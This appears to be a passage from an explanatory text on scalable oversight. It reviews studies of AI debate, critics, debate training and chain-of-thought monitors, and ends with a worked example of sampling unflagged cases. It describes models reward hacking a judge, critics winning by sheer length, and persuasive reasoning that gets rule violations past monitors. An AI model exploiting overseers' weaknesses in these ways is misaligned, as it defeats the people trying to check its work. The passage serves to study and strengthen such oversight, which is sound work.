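A debate can bring out facts that one side leaves out, but judges may still respond to the way each side presents them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Both debaters knew the whole story and were told not to invent facts. In most versions, the researchers had one side use a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon, faulty logic or extra length. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

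The researchers gave this advantage to the right side as often as to the wrong one, so the shift did not depend on which side was right. They used only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, rewriting the others until they did, so the figure does not describe typical debates. The experiment was also too small to establish an effect for any single style.

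The judge must also be able to use what the second adviser contributes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Nothing is hidden from the judge, so the critic can help only by pointing out what to check.

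Adding the critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It didn't help in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors. In one of those two pairings, the judge without a critic checked the solution for itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, this fell to 16–31%, as the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

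On the programming problems, adding a second adviser who defended its own solution did not close the gap with debate. This fits the earlier point that more evidence from the same selector does little to correct its bias. A single opening critique helped about as much as a full debate with rebuttals.

Training makes the judge's task harder, because a model rewarded for convincing the judge can learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval rose while the share of correct answers eventually fell. With a critic rewarded for exposing errors, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Merlin-Arthur classifiers use an opponent for a similar purpose.

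The critic can also be misleading. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every case, whether or not the solution was wrong. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but restricted what an honest critic could explain.

### When the evidence is the model's own reasoning

An overseer who reads a chain of thought is in much the same position as a judge with one adviser, since the model may have written the reasoning to support an answer it already favoured. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) had monitors judge whether answers followed a set of written principles, with and without the model's reasoning. Llama 3 8B, a small monitor, sometimes correctly flagged an answer without the reasoning but approved it with the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a stronger monitor, made this mistake in zero to two of about 60 cases.

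Howe and Carroll counted only changes in this direction. Reading the reasoning may also help the small monitor catch some violations, so their figures do not show whether it makes the monitor worse overall.

Howe and Carroll point out that motivated reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model reports it faithfully. In one example, the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose an immediate reward and reasoned that it might not need the larger one in a year. This convinced even the stronger monitor. That reasoning may have led to the choice, in which case the record was faithful and better tests of faithfulness would not catch the fault.

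Suppose a model writes a convincing justification for 90% of the answers that follow its principles and 80% of those that violate them. A convincing justification then favours compliance by a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1 to 1. The overseer needs to know how often the model can convincingly justify an answer that violates its principles, and cannot learn this from the quality of one justification.

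A monitor could judge each answer twice, first alone and then with the reasoning, and send the case for closer inspection if it flags the answer the first time but approves it the second. This would double the number of checks, and Howe and Carroll did not test it as a safeguard.

### Reviewing only the flagged cases

Strong monitors are expensive, so developers may let a small one read everything and pass suspicious cases to a larger model or a person. Howe and Carroll point out that a small monitor is unlikely to pass a case on if the reasoning it reads has convinced it. A stronger reviewer that could have caught the violation may therefore never see it.

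The model first selects what goes into its reasoning, and the monitor then selects which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers violate the rules, and half of those violations come with persuasive reasoning. The monitor flags 30 of the 100 violations with persuasive reasoning, 90 of the 100 without it, and 490 harmless answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violation with persuasive reasoning | 30 | 70 |
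| Violation with unpersuasive reasoning | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless answer | 490 | 9,310 |

A reviewer who judges all 610 flagged cases perfectly will find 120 violations, three quarters of them with unpersuasive reasoning. Among the 80 violations that the monitor missed, seven out of eight have persuasive reasoning. The reviewer, who sees only the flagged cases, could easily conclude that most violations have unpersuasive reasoning. If developers then improve the monitor using only the reviewed cases, they will have few examples of the kind it misses most.

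The remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged cases as well. A sample of 500 from the 9,390 unflagged answers would contain about four violations on average. Each sampled answer represents about 19 unflagged answers, so multiplying the number of violations found by 19, as in the weighting of hospital patients, gives a rough estimate of how many the monitor is missing. The estimate depends on the reviewer recognising violations that come with persuasive reasoning, so it would be sensible to judge each sampled answer before reading the reasoning that may have convinced the monitor.
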